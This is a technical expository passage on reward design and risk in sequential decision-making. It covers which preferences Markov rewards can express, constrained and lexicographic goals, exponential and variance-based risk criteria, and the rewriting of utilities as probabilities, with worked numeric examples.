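Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, simplified the conditions. Under their memorylessness axiom, the preference between two futures from a state does not depend on the history leading up to that state. With this axiom and the four utility axioms, preferences can be represented by giving each step a reward and a positive multiplier on the utility of everything that follows.

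When the multiplier depends on the action, always choosing the larger immediate reward can be worth less than always choosing the smaller one. Suppose a dangerous job pays 2 this year but leaves only a one-half chance of being fit to work next year, while a safe job pays 1 without that risk. Next year's choice is between jobs that pay 5 and 4. Taking the better-paid job both times is worth 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, while taking the worse-paid job both times is worth 1 + 4 = 5. The multiplier here is the chance of being able to continue. A discount factor can be read the same way, except that it does not depend on the action.

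Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also found a stronger condition, additivity, that sets every multiplier to 1. If one history has a better first part and a better second part than another, it is then always at least as good overall. Path-obliviousness is stronger still, because only the starting and final states matter. The utility is then a difference in potential, as in shaping without discounting. They give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, unlike gymnastics and figure skating, where the whole performance counts.

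| Condition added to the four utility axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h |
|---|---|
| None | Any number, chosen separately for each history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Temporal γ-indifference with one γ for all steps | r(t) + γu(h) |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state) |

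Apart from steps that end an episode, temporal γ-indifference is the same as memorylessness with multipliers no larger than 1.

### Goals that need a memory

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) covers three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. It gives examples of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

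Making one particular policy optimal is easy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do this with a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. Difficulties arise when several policies are acceptable. For example, a designer may want a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

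A smaller example shows why. Suppose a householder wants the heating on once a day, in the morning or the evening but not both, and the state is only the time of day. Let e be the reward for heating in the evening minus the reward for not doing so. Then e must be negative for heating only in the morning to beat heating twice, but positive for heating only in the evening to beat not heating at all. Bowling and colleagues call this an entailment case, because rewards that make the two acceptable policies optimal make the other two optimal too.

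Abel and colleagues found goals with no suitable reward in nearly every setting they tried. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Some failures arose only because all the acceptable policies had to be equally good. If heating twice is the only unacceptable plan, a reward of −1 for each heating puts that plan last, with totals of 0, −1, −1 and −2 for the four plans. But any rewards that make the other three plans equally good make heating twice equally good too. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that, for a known environment, finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

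The usual fix for an entailment case is to enlarge the state. The heating goal violates the fifth axiom because the better action in the evening depends on whether the heating was on in the morning. If the state records this, the designer can give a reward of 1 in the evening for doing the opposite. The same fix works for an agent that penalises variance in its return, if the state includes the return so far.

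Treating every history as a separate state makes the problem larger. With hourly readings of 20, 15 or 10 °C, there are 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, possible days. A learner would hardly ever see the same state twice, so it would have little chance to learn from experience. Most goals need much less memory. The householder who cares about the coldest hour needs only the lowest reading so far, which has three possible values.

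Haskell worked out the smallest memory that suffices for a broad class of preferences over a fixed number of steps. Two histories can count as the same state if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whenever the same plan follows both, and remain equivalent after any shared next step. Pitis merged histories similarly, but noted that there may be too many merged states to list even when the environment has finitely many states. A designer also has to know which facts about the past matter, and the agent has to be able to observe or remember them.

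Enlarging the state also weakens the reward hypothesis. If the state can include the whole history, the change-in-utility reward is Markov, so every preference that satisfies the four utility axioms can be written as a sum of Markov rewards. The hypothesis therefore adds nothing to expected utility theory unless we first limit what the state can include.

### Limits on an average

Extra memory cannot help when preferences violate one of the original four axioms, because no single-number utility then exists to divide into rewards for each step. Bowling and colleagues showed that constrained problems, in which the aim is to maximise one expected total while keeping another within a limit, can violate both Independence and Continuity.

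Suppose a householder wants as much comfort as possible while spending at most $4 a day on average. The householder prefers any plan within the limit to any plan above it.

| Setting | Cost per day | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Off | $0 | 0 |
| Low | $4 | 5 |
| High | $6 | 9 |

She prefers low to high, because high is over the limit. Her preference reverses when each is mixed equally with off. Half low and half off costs $2 and gives a comfort of 2.5, while half high and half off costs $3 and gives 4.5. Both mixtures are within the limit, so she prefers the one with high, which violates Independence.

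Her preferences also violate continuity. She ranks low above off and off above high, so continuity requires some mixture of low and high to be exactly as good as off. No such mixture exists, because low for certain is better than off, and any mixture with even a small chance of high costs more than $4 on average and is worse than off.

A designer might replace the limit with a penalty of 1.5 units of comfort per dollar. High and off then both score 0, and low scores −1. The householder's best plan within the limit is to choose high at random on two thirds of days and off on the rest, which costs $4 and gives 6 units of comfort on average. With a penalty of 1.5, that plan scores the same as always choosing high or always choosing off, so the reward gives the agent no reason to respect the limit. With a lower penalty, always choosing high is best, and with a higher one, always choosing off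 is best.

One response is to deny that the limit is a coherent goal. The householder probably does not think that spending an average of $4.01 is worse than having no heating. In that case, the limit roughly approximates preferences that a reward could express. But this response rules out a very common way of stating budgets and safety standards, and the designer still has to find the real trade-off.

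The alternative is to keep two reward functions and use a method designed for constrained problems. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that this gives up some convenient properties of ordinary problems. The best policy may have to act at random, as in the heating example, and the best fixed policy may depend on where the system starts.

### Strict priorities

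Other goals violate only Continuity. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers instead of a single number. The chooser compares the expected values of the first numbers, and compares the second ones only if those are equal. This order is called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

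Shakerinava and colleagues applied this to safety. Their Safety First axiom is that any chance of one particular unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. Each safe outcome o then has the utility (0, u(o)), and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0). The average of the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, so the chooser first minimises that probability and then maximises ordinary utility among equally safe options.

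Suppose one heater has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fire and gives a comfort of 9. Another has a 0.9-in-a-million chance and gives no comfort. Under Safety First, the second heater is better. Under an ordinary reward with a penalty for fires, the second heater is better only if the penalty is above 90 million. However large the penalty, the first heater would be better if the difference in risk were small enough.

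For problems with many steps, Shakerinava and colleagues also assume memorylessness and get a list of rewards for each step, with a matrix in place of the discount factor. If the discounting is strong enough, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, as in ordinary problems with a single reward. Lexicographic preferences satisfy Independence, unlike the preferences in constrained problems.

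Under strict priorities, the lower priority hardly ever matters. Two options rarely have exactly the same risk, so someone who followed Safety First would give up any amount of comfort for a tiny gain in safety. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill do not behave like this. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that cases with no acceptable trade-off may be uncommon, and that lexicographic problems remain hard to solve. They also note that an ordinary reward may be enough for a particular task in a known environment.

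### Several objectives at once

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same way as a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from special cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priorities, limits on an average, or maximising the worst-performing objective. They compare the result to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

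The last of these is a natural idea of fairness. Suppose two tenants share a heater that can warm one room a day, and a warm room is worth 1 to its tenant. If the same tenant always gets the heater, the other gets 0. If they toss a coin for it every day, each gets 0.5 a day on average, so the worse-off tenant does better. Under a single reward, the value of the daily coin toss is halfway between the values of the two plans that always give the heater to the same tenant, so it can never be higher than both.

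Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, since training often ends with an imperfect policy. A designer who can reliably find the best policy may not need the whole ranking to be correct.

Learning algorithms for strict priorities and for constraints already exist, but each works for only one rule. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and finds none that can express nearly everything and is also easy to optimise with current methods. For example, reward machines, which switch between reward functions as events occur, and long-run average rewards can each express goals that the other cannot.

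### Goals about what could happen

Some goals depend on what an agent would do in states it never reaches. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states, one of them unreachable, in which the only acceptable policy takes a certain action in the unreachable state. A policy that differs only in that action produces identical histories, so every reward gives the two policies the same value. Bowling and colleagues call this a steady-state case.

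Their reply is that the outcomes are the same, so no preference between outcomes is at stake. Pitis similarly includes an axiom that makes the agent indifferent between such policies. Yet people do care about what a device would do in situations that never arise. A householder may prefer a heater that would switch itself off in a fire to one that would not, even if there is never a fire. A natural answer is that she cannot be certain there will never be one. Once a fire has some probability, the two heaters produce different distributions over histories, and an ordinary reward can rank one above the other. The drawback is that the designer has to anticipate the situations that matter and give each of them some probability.

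Skalse and Abate describe a related class of goals, which they call modal. Their example is the instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting state. The agent does not have to return, so a record of where it went may not show whether it obeyed. Suppose a cleaning robot must always be able to get back to its charger. Going through a door that locks behind it breaks the rule, but the same step is harmless in a building with the same layout where the door stays unlocked.

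For any one building, a designer can list the places the robot cannot return from and penalise it for entering them. Skalse and Abate proved that some ordinary reward always works in this way for a known environment, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the modal part of the goal makes no real difference. Abel and colleagues found a similar limit for the kinds of task they studied, where a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no one reward that suits them all.

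The alternative is to let the reward depend on the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate sketch how an algorithm might do this, and existing work on avoiding side effects takes a similar approach. The agent then needs a model of its environment, which reinforcement learning was meant to make unnecessary. A designer could also call the robot back at random times and reward it for arriving. This needs only an ordinary reward, but it turns the rule into a trade-off, so a large enough reward beyond a locking door could still lead the robot to go through.

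## How does each vocabulary handle risk?

Even with agreed rewards, a policy usually produces a spread of possible returns, so comparing policies requires a rule, called the *aggregation*, that turns each spread into one number. Reinforcement learning and optimal control normally take the average return or cost. Expected utility theory also takes an average, but of utilities, which already reflect the chooser's attitude to risk because they come from preferences between gambles. Changing the sign of a cost always gives a reward, but it gives a utility only if the chooser cares only about the average cost.

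Suppose one policy always returns 4 and another returns 0 or 10 with equal chances. An agent that maximises expected return takes the gamble, which averages 5. A person whose utility is the square root of the return takes the certain 4, because its utility is √4 = 2 and the gamble's average utility is ½√10, or about 1.58.

### Certainty equivalents

The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the certain return that the chooser finds as good as the gamble. If R is the return and U the utility function, it is U⁻¹(E[U(R)]). With the square root as the utility function, the expected utility is 1.58 and the certainty equivalent is 1.58², or 2.5, so this person would trade the gamble for any certain return above 2.5.

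A chooser is risk-averse if the certainty equivalent is below the average, which happens when the utility curve flattens as the return grows. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, measure the strength of the aversion by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −U″/U′. For Bernoulli's logarithm of wealth x, the coefficient is 1/x, so the aversion fades as wealth grows. For an exponential utility the coefficient is the same at every level of wealth, and the certainty equivalent is

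(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)].

A negative β makes the chooser risk-averse and a positive β makes her risk-seeking. For the gamble between 0 and 10, the choice flips at a β of about −0.082:

| β | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5 | Gamble |
| −0.05 | 4.38 | Gamble |
| −0.1 | 3.80 | Certain 4 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | Certain 4 |

When β is close to zero, the certainty equivalent is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The gamble has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so at β = −0.1 the approximation gives 3.75, close to the true value of 3.80. At β = −0.5 the approximation gives −1.25, which is lower than the gamble's worst outcome.

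For costs, the corresponding rule is to minimise (1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)], where C is the total cost and θ = −β. *Risk Sensitive Utility*, a set of lecture notes based on Peter Whittle's work, gives the general conversion, in which the disutility of a cost z is −U(−z). Changing the sign of the rewards but not the sign of β makes a risk-averse controller risk-seeking.

### Why the exponential form keeps the Bellman equation

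In the Bellman equation, an action's value depends only on what comes after it. Ignoring past rewards doesn't change the choice when the aim is to maximize the average return, because those rewards add the same amount to every option. The same is true of the exponential rule. Since exp(β(c + R)) = exp(βc) × exp(βR), a past reward of c adds exactly c to every certainty equivalent. With β = −0.1 and 100 already received, the gamble is worth 103.80 and the certain option 104, so the certain option is still better.

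With the square root, by contrast, the choice depends on the reward already received. After a reward of 100, the certain 4 gives a utility of √104, or 10.20, and the gamble gives an expected utility of ½(√100 + √110), or 10.24. The person who refused the gamble at the start now takes it, so their policy has to keep track of the total reward so far.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson founded the study of risk-sensitive decision processes in 1972 with *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which maximises a certainty equivalent with constant risk sensitivity. For a task without discounting and with a fixed number of steps, where the state includes the steps remaining, the Bellman equation becomes

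V\*(s) = maxₐ (1/β) ln E[exp(β(r + V\*(s′)))].

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that, among continuous rules for such tasks, a recursion of this kind can exactly optimise only the mean, the exponential rule and rules that rank policies in the same way as one of these. Their proof starts from two requirements. The first is the Independence axiom, which leaves only expected utilities. The second is that adding the same amount to every return must not reverse the ranking of two distributions of returns, which leaves only linear and exponential utilities. The theorem also applies to algorithms that store the whole distribution of returns for each state.

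Other rules need a larger state. In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder showed that an ordinary decision process can handle certainty equivalents in general if its state also includes the rewards or costs so far. The larger state requires much more computation.

A theorem by Skalse and Abate seems to contradict the success of the exponential rule. They proved that if the discount factor is fixed at 0.5 or more, no Markov reward has a return equal to an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of another reward's return. But the exponential utility does fit a sum of rewards if the discount factor can vary from step to step. Let U = (exp(βR) − 1)/β, which ranks gambles in the same way as the certainty equivalent. For a step t with reward r, followed by a history h,

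U(t·h) = (exp(βr) − 1)/β + exp(βr) U(h).

This has the form r(t) + γ(t)u(h) from the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, as long as β is negative and none of the rewards are negative. With β = −0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 6.32, and the utility of everything later is multiplied by 0.37.

A fixed discount factor, by contrast, makes an agent following the exponential rule change its attitude to risk over time. After k steps the remaining rewards count for only γᵏ as much, which has the same effect as shrinking β to γᵏβ. With γ = 0.9 and β = −0.1, an agent that meets the same gamble at every step refuses it twice and then accepts it, because by the third step the effective β is −0.081. In *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) say these problems are hard to solve because the policy changes in this way.

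One alternative is to take a new certainty equivalent at every step and discount it. The best policy then need not change over time, but the quantity it maximises is no longer the certainty equivalent of the discounted return.

### A penalty on variance

A simpler way to express caution is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average return. Harry Markowitz popularised this criterion in finance in 1952. It also suits manufacturers that want uniform components. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which this criterion makes the best action depend on past rewards. An agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Either way, it reaches the same state, where it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a certain reward of 1. It can eliminate the variance only by choosing 1 after receiving 0, and 0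 after receiving 1, so that the total is always 1.

Suppose the agent's score is the mean of its total reward minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Compensating for the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. But the compensating agent gives up a reward it could have had whenever the first reward is high, and its total is never higher than if it had always chosen 1. An agent that maximised the expected value of a utility that increases with the return would never choose this plan.

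The agent will also abandon the plan if it reconsiders after receiving a first reward of 1. The remaining choice is then between a certain 0 and a certain 1, and it will take the 1. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) traces this inconsistency to a difference between means and variances. The overall mean is the average of the means for each case, but variances do not combine this way. If the agent always chooses 1, the variance after the first reward is zero in both cases, but the overall variance is 0.25.

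Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved that finding a policy with a given mean and variance is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably does not exist. For example, a task might end at once with a total of 0 half the time. The other half, the agent goes through a list of numbers and chooses whether to add or subtract each one. The total has no variance only if it is always 0, so the agent must split the list into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known hard problem.

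### Noise as an opponent

Risk-averse control can also be interpreted as a defence against an opponent. In the earlier example of the room at 22 °C, a single correction u has a cost of u² + (2 − u)², and the best correction without noise is 1. If a draught changes the temperature by a random amount w, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the cost becomes u² + (2 − u + w)². The average cost is 1 higher for every u, so the best correction is still 1. Control engineers use the term *certainty equivalence* for this property, in which the best controller for a system without noise is also the best one with noise. The term is easy to confuse with a certainty equivalent, which is a different concept.

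The property fails under the exponential rule. With θ between 0 and 0.5, averaging over the draught leaves the controller to minimise

u² + (2 − u)²/(1 − 2θ).

At θ = 0.25, the best correction rises from 1 to 4/3. This raises the average cost from 3 to 3.22 but lowers the variance of the cost from 6 to 3.78.

The fraction in this formula is also the solution to a different problem:

(2 − u)²/(1 − 2θ) = max over w of [(2 − u + w)² − w²/(2θ)].

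The cautious controller therefore makes the same correction as one facing an opponent who chooses the draught w to maximise the cost minus a penalty of w²/(2θ). Whittle called this opponent the "phantom other". At θ = 0.25 the penalty is 2w². It falls towards w² as θ approaches 0.5, and beyond that point the opponent could raise the cost, net of the penalty, without limit. The average of exp(θC) is then infinite for every correction, so the controller has no basis for choosing between them. Whittle called such a failure "neurotic breakdown".

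In 1973, the engineer D. H. Jacobson connected linear-quadratic control under an exponential cost with deterministic games. Whittle developed risk-sensitive control of such systems further in 1981. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits Jacobson with linking risk-sensitive control, for a class of linear systems, to H-infinity control, a method for designing controllers that withstand the worst disturbance of a given size.

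In practice, the engineer has to recalculate the controller whenever the noise changes. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, found an exception for noise that the controller adds to its own action, for example to help detect an attacker who replays old sensor readings. The best rule stays the same if the cost is calculated from the action actually taken, including the added noise. In the room example, the cost after averaging over the draught is a parabola in the actual correction, with its lowest point at 4/3. Symmetrical noise spreads the actual correction evenly around the intended one, so 4/3 is still the best correction to aim for.

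The opponent can also change probabilities instead of adding a disturbance. If p is the original distribution and β is negative, then

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)] = min over q of { average of R under q + (1/|β|) Σ q ln(q/p) }.

The *relative entropy*, Σ q ln(q/p), measures how far q departs from p. In the gamble between 0 and 10 with β = −0.1, the opponent cuts the chance of 10 from 50% to about 27%. This lowers the average to 2.69, and adding the opponent's penalty of 1.11 gives the certainty equivalent of 3.80.

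Because 3.80 is the minimum over every possible q, it also gives a lower bound on the average return when the designer's probabilities are wrong. If the true chance of 10 is 40%, the relative entropy is about 0.02, so the average return must be at least 3.80 − 10 × 0.02 = 3.60, and it is actually 4. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* uses a bound of this type to argue that risk-sensitive controllers perform acceptably even when their model is inaccurate.

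Robust control sets a fixed limit on how far the opponent can change the probabilities, instead of penalising the change. If the chance of getting 10 rather than 0 can be anywhere between 30% and 70%, the worst average is 3, so a certain 4 is better. A Bellman equation still works if the opponent can choose separately for each state and action. If the choices are linked, as when one unknown fault affects many states, the opponent's best choice in one state depends on its choices in the others, and the simple recursion fails.

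### Moving risk between the parts of a problem

Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, unify these cases by dividing a decision problem into dynamics, return and aggregation. The dynamics determine how likely each history is, the return scores each history, and the aggregation reduces the distribution of scores to one number. They proved that a Bellman equation holds if all three are compatible with the same state. The state must contain whatever the next step's probabilities and rewards depend on. Aggregating in stages must give the same answer as aggregating all at once, and the aggregation must allow a reward that is already known to be taken out of the calculation.

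| Aggregation | Works in stages | Known rewards can be taken out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential certainty equivalent | Yes | Yes |
| Square-root certainty equivalent | Yes | No |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | No | Yes |
| Conditional value at risk | No | Yes |

The conditions also cover returns that are not sums. The householder who cares only about the coldest hour does not need to record the lowest temperature so far if she judges each plan by its worst possible outcome instead of averaging over the possible outcomes. The worst case for the whole day is the worse of the current hour and the worst case for the remaining hours, so a recursion can combine the two directly.

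When the parts of a description do not fit together, one can enlarge the state or move the difficulty to another part. Rosas and colleagues describe such a move between aggregation and return. Two people might compare an even gamble between 0 and 10 with a certain return of 4. One keeps these returns and compares certainty equivalents, which at β = −0.1 are 3.80 for the gamble and 4 for the certain option. The other replaces each return R with (1 − exp(−0.1R))/0.1 and takes ordinary averages, which are 3.16 and 3.30. Both rank all policies in the same way, so we cannot tell from their choices whether the exponential curve belongs to the goal or to the attitude to risk.

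The curve has to apply to the return of the whole history. Taking the square root of each reward separately would make two rewards of 5 worth 4.47 and a single reward of 10 worth 3.16, even if both were certain. That is a preference for spreading rewards over time, which is different from an attitude to risk.

The attitude to risk can also be moved from the aggregation into the probabilities. The *conditional value at risk* at level α is the average return over the worst share α of cases. (In finance it usually has the opposite sign, because it measures losses.) At α = 0.8, the worst 80 cases in 100 of the gamble include all 50 with a return of 0 and 30 with a return of 10, so the average is 3.75 and the certain 4 ranks higher. An ordinary average gives the same 3.75 if the chances of 0 and 10 change from 50% each to 62.5% and 37.5%.

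These new probabilities depend on the rewards and the policy, since both affect which cases are the worst. A designer therefore cannot distort the environment's probabilities once and then run an ordinary learning algorithm. A formula in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's survey offers a way round this. The conditional value at risk is the largest value, over all targets η, of

η − (1/α) × (the average shortfall below η).

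The best target for the gamble is 10, which gives 10 − 1.25 × 5 = 3.75. For any fixed target, the objective is an ordinary expected utility, so a planner can include the running total in the state, solve the problem for each target, and compare the results.

Rosas and colleagues say that all of their exchanges were already known, including one between probabilities and returns that underlies active inference. Economists had long studied distorted probabilities, and control theorists had already derived the opponent from the exponential rule. The paper adds a common set of conditions, a way to repair a problem that violates one of them, and a description of the exchanges as relations between the same three parts. For sums of rewards, the theorem of Marthe and colleagues gives a converse by showing that only the first two rows of the table can support an exact recursion without a larger state.

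The way wealth changes over time can also make people appear risk-averse. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) assumes that people want their own wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a bet multiplies the player's wealth by 1.6 or 0.5 with equal chances. Average wealth grows by 5% per round, but a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.8, so almost everyone who keeps playing eventually loses nearly all their wealth. Someone who wants long-run growth refuses the bet, as would someone with logarithmic utility. If each round instead added or subtracted a fixed amount, the same person would maximise average wealth.

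Peters and Adamou showed that every invertible utility function corresponds to some process of this kind. Their account predicts that a person's attitude to risk will change if her wealth starts to grow in a different way, and they cite experiments that support this. The account is less convincing for a choice someone faces only once, such as whether to buy Bernoulli's lottery ticket, because a single bet has no long run.

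## How can a utility be rewritten as a probability?

Any utility function over finitely many outcomes has a matching probability distribution, in which better outcomes are more probable. If uᵢ is the utility of outcome i, the distribution is

qᵢ = exp(uᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, Z is 11.11 and the probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Each extra unit of utility makes an outcome about 2.72 times as probable. Taking logarithms gives uᵢ = ln qᵢ + ln Z, so a utility is a log-probability plus a constant.

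### Utility as description length

The distribution q expresses a goal, and it need not resemble what actually happens. If p is the distribution of outcomes that a policy produces, the policy's expected utility is

Σ pᵢuᵢ = ln Z + Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = ln Z − H(p; q).

The last term, H(p; q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, is the *cross-entropy*. It is the average surprisal of the outcomes, where an outcome's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability under q. Since ln Z is the same for every policy, maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy.

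Rosas and colleagues describe this as minimising a description length. An efficient code uses short codewords for probable outcomes and long ones for improbable ones. The best code for q uses about −log₂ q bits for each outcome, which comes to 3.47, 2.03 and 0.59 bits for the three outcomes above. Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over a long record. Each extra unit of utility saves 1.44 bits, so the results of the agent with the highest expected utility take the fewest bits to record in this code.

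For a continuous quantity such as temperature, a probability density replaces the probabilities. The householder's utility of −x², where x is the deviation from 20 °C, corresponds to a bell curve centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.71 °C. Her neighbour's utility of −|x| corresponds to a curve with a sharp peak and fatter tails. The two curves fall at different rates, which reflects the two people's different choices between gambles.

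The rewriting fails if Z is infinite. For example, if utility equals the number of ducats a person owns and that number has no upper limit, no such distribution exists. Outcomes can still be compared, because the difference between two codeword lengths does not involve Z.

### Maximising and matching

With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, an agent that maximises expected utility always takes the third outcome and gets 2, so its choices do not follow the distribution q. An agent that matched q would take the third outcome two thirds of the time and get 1.58 on average.

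The difference comes from the *entropy* of the agent's own outcomes, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how spread out they are. Cross-entropy is the sum of this entropy and the relative entropy D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Therefore

Σ pᵢuᵢ + H(p) = ln Z − D(p‖q).

The divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so an agent that matches q maximises expected utility plus entropy:

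| Agent | Expected utility | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the third outcome | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Matches q | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.41 |

The two goals coincide when the agent cannot change the entropy. Suppose it can only choose how to assign the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three outcomes. Every assignment has an entropy of 0.90, so the one with the highest expected utility is also the closest to q.

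Matching also requires a choice of scale. Doubling every utility leaves all choices between gambles unchanged, but it changes q to 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. The general formula is qᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ)/Z, where τ is a positive number called the *temperature*, a name from physics:

| Temperature τ | Probabilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility of matching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.186, 0.307, 0.506 | 1.32 |
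| 1 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 1.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 2.00 |

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not fix the scale of utility, so they cannot determine the temperature. This does not affect a maximiser, which chooses the third outcome at any temperature. Someone who wants an agent to match a distribution has to determine the temperature some other way.

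*Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices* (Ortega and Tishby, 2016) goes further and treats "this future has more reward" and "this future is more likely" as equivalent statements. Its agents maximise reward minus a cost for information, and their behaviour matches a distribution. The equivalence does not hold for a pure maximiser. It never takes the first or second outcome, so it cannot be inferred from its behaviour that one has a utility of 0 and the other a utility of 1. The same problem affects any attempt to infer a system's goal from its long-run behaviour.

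### Exchanging beliefs and desires

Expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities, which leaves some freedom to move a factor from one to the other. The best-known way to do this is a *Jeffrey–Bolker rotation*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It replaces p and u with

p′ᵢ = (1 + kuᵢ)pᵢ / Σⱼ (1 + kuⱼ)pⱼ and u′ᵢ = uᵢ/(1 + kuᵢ),

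where k is any number that keeps 1 + ku above zero for every outcome. As Rosas and colleagues show, an option with an expected utility of E then has a new expected utility of E/(1 + kE). This rises whenever E rises, so the options stay in the same order.

Suppose a coin toss pays a prize worth 2 on heads and nothing on tails, and the alternative is a certain prize worth 1. A person who gives heads a 50% chance is indifferent between the toss and the certain prize. With k = 1, the rotation describes someone who gives heads a 75% chance and values the heads prize at 0.67 and the certain prize at 0.5. This person is also indifferent, because 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5. If the first person's probability of heads rises to 60%, the second person's rises to 82%, and both prefer the toss.

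We could tell these people apart by asking them about the coin, or by moving the prize to tails. The second person would then have to give tails a 75% chance, because the rotated belief gives more probability to the side with the better prize. Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected utility theory excludes such beliefs, since it requires a person to give the coin the same probabilities whichever bet she makes. Jeffrey's version has no such requirement, so its probabilities and utilities are less definite.

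Statistics has a similar exchange between *priors*, which are probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and losses. Suppose a boiler makes an odd noise. One householder gives a fault a 10% chance, and assigns a loss of 10 to ignoring a fault and 1 to calling an engineer needlessly. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 if she ignores the noise and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if she calls, so she calls. Another householder gives a fault a 50% chance and sets the losses at 2 and 1.8, which gives the same expected losses. New evidence changes the ratio between the two expected losses by the same factor for both people, so they will always act alike.

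A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. According to the *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior if there are finitely many possible states. An observer can therefore describe any admissible rule as the best response to some beliefs, but could describe it equally well with other beliefs and correspondingly different losses.

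### Control as inference

If a utility is a log-probability, finding a good policy can become a problem of inferring what the agent probably did, given that things went well. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* traces this idea to Cooper and Shachter, who replaced reward with an extra random variable, so that maximising reward meant making a desired observation as likely as possible.

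Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the modern version. Each step has an *optimality variable* that equals 1 with probability exp(r), where r is the reward. The reward must not be positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but a designer can ensure this by subtracting the largest reward from all of them. By Bayes' rule, if the variable is 1 at every step,

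P(history | every step optimal) ∝ P(history) × exp(total reward).

Here P(history) is the probability of the history if the agent follows a default policy, such as choosing at random. When the results of actions are certain, the resulting distribution makes histories with more reward exponentially more probable than those with less, if they are equally likely under the default policy.

Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms and then takes one of two actions there. Entering the left room has a reward of −0.5, and both actions in it have a reward of 0. Entering the right room has a reward of 0, but one of the actions there has a reward of −5. The calculation runs backwards, like Bellman's:

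1. In the left room, the last step is certain to be optimal. In the right room, the chance is (1 + 0.007)/2 = 0.503 under random choice.
2. Entering the left room is optimal with probability exp(−0.5) = 0.607, and entering the right room with probability 1. The chances that both steps are optimal are therefore 0.607 for left and 0.503 for right.
3. Both rooms were equally likely to begin with, so the probability of having gone left is 0.607/(0.607 + 0.503), or 55%.

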